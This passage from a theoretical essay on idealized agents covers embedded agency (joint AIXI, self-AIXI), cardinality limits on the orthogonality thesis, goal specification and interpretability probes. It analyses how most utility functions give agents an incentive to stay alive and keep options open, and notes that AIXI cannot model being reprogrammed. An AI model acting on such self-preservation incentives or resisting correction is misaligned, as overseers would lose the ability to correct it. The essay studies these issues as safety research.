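Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change. To model her environment in full detail, she would have to model herself in full detail, and they conclude that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". This is a storage limit, which idealization can remove by giving the agent infinite memory. If a memory has a place for every whole number, and place 2*n* always repeats what is in place *n*, then the even-numbered places contain a copy of the whole memory and the odd-numbered places are still free. But infinite memory does not remove the cardinality limit, because any memory has more sets of possible contents than possible contents.

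Demski and Garrabrant also describe a difficulty unrelated to storage. Someone must map a road that is still being built, and the builders will look at the map and build the road so that the map is wrong. The builders' response, like the function that swaps 0 and 1, has no fixed point, so no map can be accurate.

Recent work includes agents in their own models by having them predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct version, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict the whole sequence of actions and responses, as if a single program generated both. But no such program generates joint AIXI's own choices, so its true history may match none of its hypotheses.

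Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can spoil even a very easy prediction. In their example, the environment repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct responses shrinks to zero, whereas with ordinary AIXI it always stays above some fixed positive number. No one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad sequences. Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes.

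Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. At each step, it takes the action that would be best given how it predicts it will behave afterward. The agent's guarantees require its actual policy to be among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a version that meets this condition.

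Meulemans and colleagues study agents that have hypotheses about whole universes. They say a theory of such agents should provide countable classes of policies, environments and universes, each containing every computable example. Combining any policy in the first class with any environment in the second should produce a universe in the third. The class of policies should also contain a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are exactly the universes in the third class. They show how to meet all these conditions with agents that come as close as one likes to the ideal.

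Cardinality is not an obstacle here, because ℵ₀ policies and ℵ₀ environments have only ℵ₀ × ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ combinations. The conditions also do not imply Kaplan's principle, because the theory requires only an agent with suitable starting credences, not an agent for every set of universes.

Meulemans and colleagues also require something like regularity, namely that the agent have positive credence in every finite history. Otherwise, if the agent were certain that it would not take an action, its credence in any outcome conditional on that action would be 0/0, which is undefined. An agent can meet this requirement because there are only ℵ₀ finite histories. For example, it could treat every action and response as equally likely at each step. Each infinite history would then have credence 0.

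These agents are still not fully part of their worlds, because Meulemans and colleagues set aside the possibility of something rewriting an agent's policy. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go furthest, treating the agent as just bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

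### Claims about every goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a highly intelligent machine need not have humane goals. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows for some "weak constraints", such as that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complex goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

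In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent might want to prove a mathematical statement constructed so that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals.

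Cardinality provides another reason to reject the literal reading. Suppose that every utility function on possible worlds counts as a goal, and that there are infinitely many worlds, say *κ*. Then there are 2^*κ* utility functions. If no world contains more than *κ* agents or moments, there are only *κ* combinations of a world, an agent and a moment, so almost all of the utility functions belong to no possible agent. The words "more or less" allow some exceptions, but not exceptions that vastly outnumber the other cases.

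However, no possible agent has these goals, whatever its level of intelligence, so they do not suggest any connection between intelligence and goals. We can restrict the thesis to goals that some possible agent has. There are at most *κ* of these, and if there are also at most *κ* levels of intelligence, there are at most *κ* combinations. The cardinality limit therefore does not rule out an agent with each combination.

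The safety argument requires only this restricted reading, or even less. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The warning is justified if a highly intelligent agent could have even one harmful goal.

His main argument also considers one goal at a time. Anyone who denies that an efficient agent with a particular goal *G* could exist must also deny that a motivated human society could design one, even with a million years and huge resources, and that any course of training or evolution could produce one. These denials are very hard to believe if *G* is counting sand. If *G* is a utility function that no program can represent, no program can have it as its goal, but this limit does not depend on intelligence.

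Some safety arguments concern what most goals have in common. Turner and Tadepalli argue that most utility functions give an agent reason to keep its options open. In their example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left but can reach either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
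| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases, whichever three different numbers are used. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

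Cardinality is the wrong measure of "most" here because there are 2^ℵ₀ utility functions for which dying is best and 2^ℵ₀ for which staying alive is best. Turner and Tadepalli instead compare utility functions within finite groups like the one in the table. Their comparison still holds if we consider only utility functions that a program can specify, because a program for one member of a group is easy to change into a program for any other. The argument is more doubtful when applied to real training, which may not be equally likely to produce each member of a group. Turner and Tadepalli also only speculate that more useful learning methods will be easier to redirect in the way their results require.

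### Goals that a text can specify

A designer has to specify an agent's goal in a finite text or program, and there are only ℵ₀ possible texts and programs. That is too few to cover every utility function, even with just three outcomes. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the third can have any of the 2^ℵ₀ values in between. This does little harm, because a fraction can approximate any value as closely as the designer likes.

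Continuous utility functions on infinite histories can be just as easy to approximate. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If we scale the total to lie between 0 and 1, the first 66 rewards determine it to within 0.001. A finite table can therefore specify the agent's goal almost exactly.

Discontinuous utility functions are usually harder to specify. There are 2^(2^ℵ₀) utility functions that assign either 0 or 1 to each infinite history. Any two of them differ by 1 at some history, so no single function can be within less than 1/2 of both at every history. Only ℵ₀ functions have finite descriptions, so they can approximate at most ℵ₀ of these utility functions that closely. Some discontinuous goals are still easy to state, such as the goal that no disaster ever happens.

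A short text can also refer to preferences that are too complicated to write down. "Do what Ann wants" specifies a single utility function, which assigns each world a value based on how well that world satisfies the preferences Ann has in it.

Goals about goals can reproduce Prior's case. Bostrom mentions that an agent might want to become motivated by compassion, which causes no paradox. But suppose all utilities are between 0 and 1, and a designer specifies that the utility of a world is 1 minus the utility assigned to it by the agent's last utility function in that world. If the agent keeps this goal to the end, the utility *u* of its world must satisfy *u* = 1 − *u*, so *u* is 1/2 whatever else the agent does. The agent would do better, with a utility of 1, if it adopted some other goal and failed at it completely. If utilities could only be 0 or 1, the agent could not keep the goal without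 contradiction.

A more realistic case is an assistant that is supposed to give its user whatever the user most wants. If the user most wants the assistant to fail, the two are in the same position as Ben and Mal. Armstrong's exclusions do not cover this case, because neither goal refers to intelligence. The designer can avoid the problem by telling the assistant to consider only the user's wishes about things other than whether the assistant succeeds.

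### Attributing beliefs and goals to real systems

Researchers also want to find out what existing AI systems believe and want. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we should explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system has a proposition as a goal or merely believes it.

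He proposes the challenge of "thought logging", which is to build a program that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests listing only the active or most important attitudes, or having the program search for attitudes that meet some criterion. (For an ideal agent, it would be enough to list the strongest belief.)

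Anyone who builds such a log must decide which kinds of content it can record. Armstrong notes that an agent could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. If the content of a goal is the set of possible worlds where it is achieved, this is the same goal as finding the largest prime number, because both sets are empty. A log meant to explain what the agent does next needs contents that distinguish the two goals. Chalmers allows for several kinds of content, including structured propositions, sets of worlds and map-like representations. He thinks we may need new notation for propositions that no human sentence expresses.

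The choice also matters in experiments. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers called probes to detect facts about the board from the network's internal activity. One probe might detect whether square e4 holds a black piece. When the researchers changed the activity to match a white piece there, the network made moves that suited the changed board. Chalmers points out that such probes detect only the propositions that researchers choose in advance.

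The board has 64 squares, and each can be black, white or empty, so 192 probes can cover every state of every square. If the network is certain of the whole position, these probes are enough to describe its belief. But there are 3^64 possible arrangements, about 3.4 × 10³⁰, and many more sets of arrangements that the network could have beliefs about. Suppose the network is certain that e4 and d3 have the same colour, with credence 1/2 that both are black and 1/2 that both are white. Accurate probes for single squares would give the same results if the network treated the two colours as independent. Researchers would need another probe, for the proposition that the colours match, to distinguish the two cases.

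Feng and colleagues reduced the number of probes by using the structure of propositions. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. With 100 names and 50 countries, such a method could report any of 5,000 propositions about who lives where.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model, made up of variables and the causal relations between them. The choice of variables determines which beliefs the AI can have in the model. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values and therefore allow 2^1024 propositions, but none of these is about anything the variables leave out.

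Prior's theorem also applies to thought logs. Suppose a system's only thought at noon is that everything in its log for noon is false. The log cannot contain only this thought, because the thought would then be true if and only if it was false. So the log must either omit the thought or include one the system did not have.

### What a specification has to state

A specification of an agent's beliefs and goals should state which events the agent has credences in, whether and how the agent appears in its own model, and which utility functions it could have. These choices differ among three of the models.

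| Model | Events | Agent's place | Possible utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man example | which of three outcomes happens | outside the outcomes | any real numbers for the outcomes |
| AIXI | how the environment responds to actions | outside the environment | total reward |
| Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents | actions and responses | inside the universe, but nothing can rewrite its policy | total reward, with later rewards counting less |

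The choice of events determines whether there can be a world for every credence function. For example, there are enough coin-flip worlds for every countably additive credence function on the Borel sets, but not for every finitely additive one on all sets of worlds. A designer who wants the agent to know its own credences must also check that this self-knowledge is consistent with the beliefs the agent should be able to have.

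The agent's place in the model determines which of its own possible futures it can reason about. AIXI's policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment, so AIXI cannot account for the possibility that someone might reprogram it. A designer who wants an agent to allow corrections to its goals needs a model in which those goals can change.

The class of utility functions determines what "any goal" means. An agent that maximizes reward, such as AIXI, is indifferent between two histories with the same rewards, even if they differ in everything else. AIXI can pursue the goal of counting sand only if its rewards depend on how much sand it counts. Armstrong's argument that AIXI could pursue any goal therefore covers only goals that a reward signal can measure.
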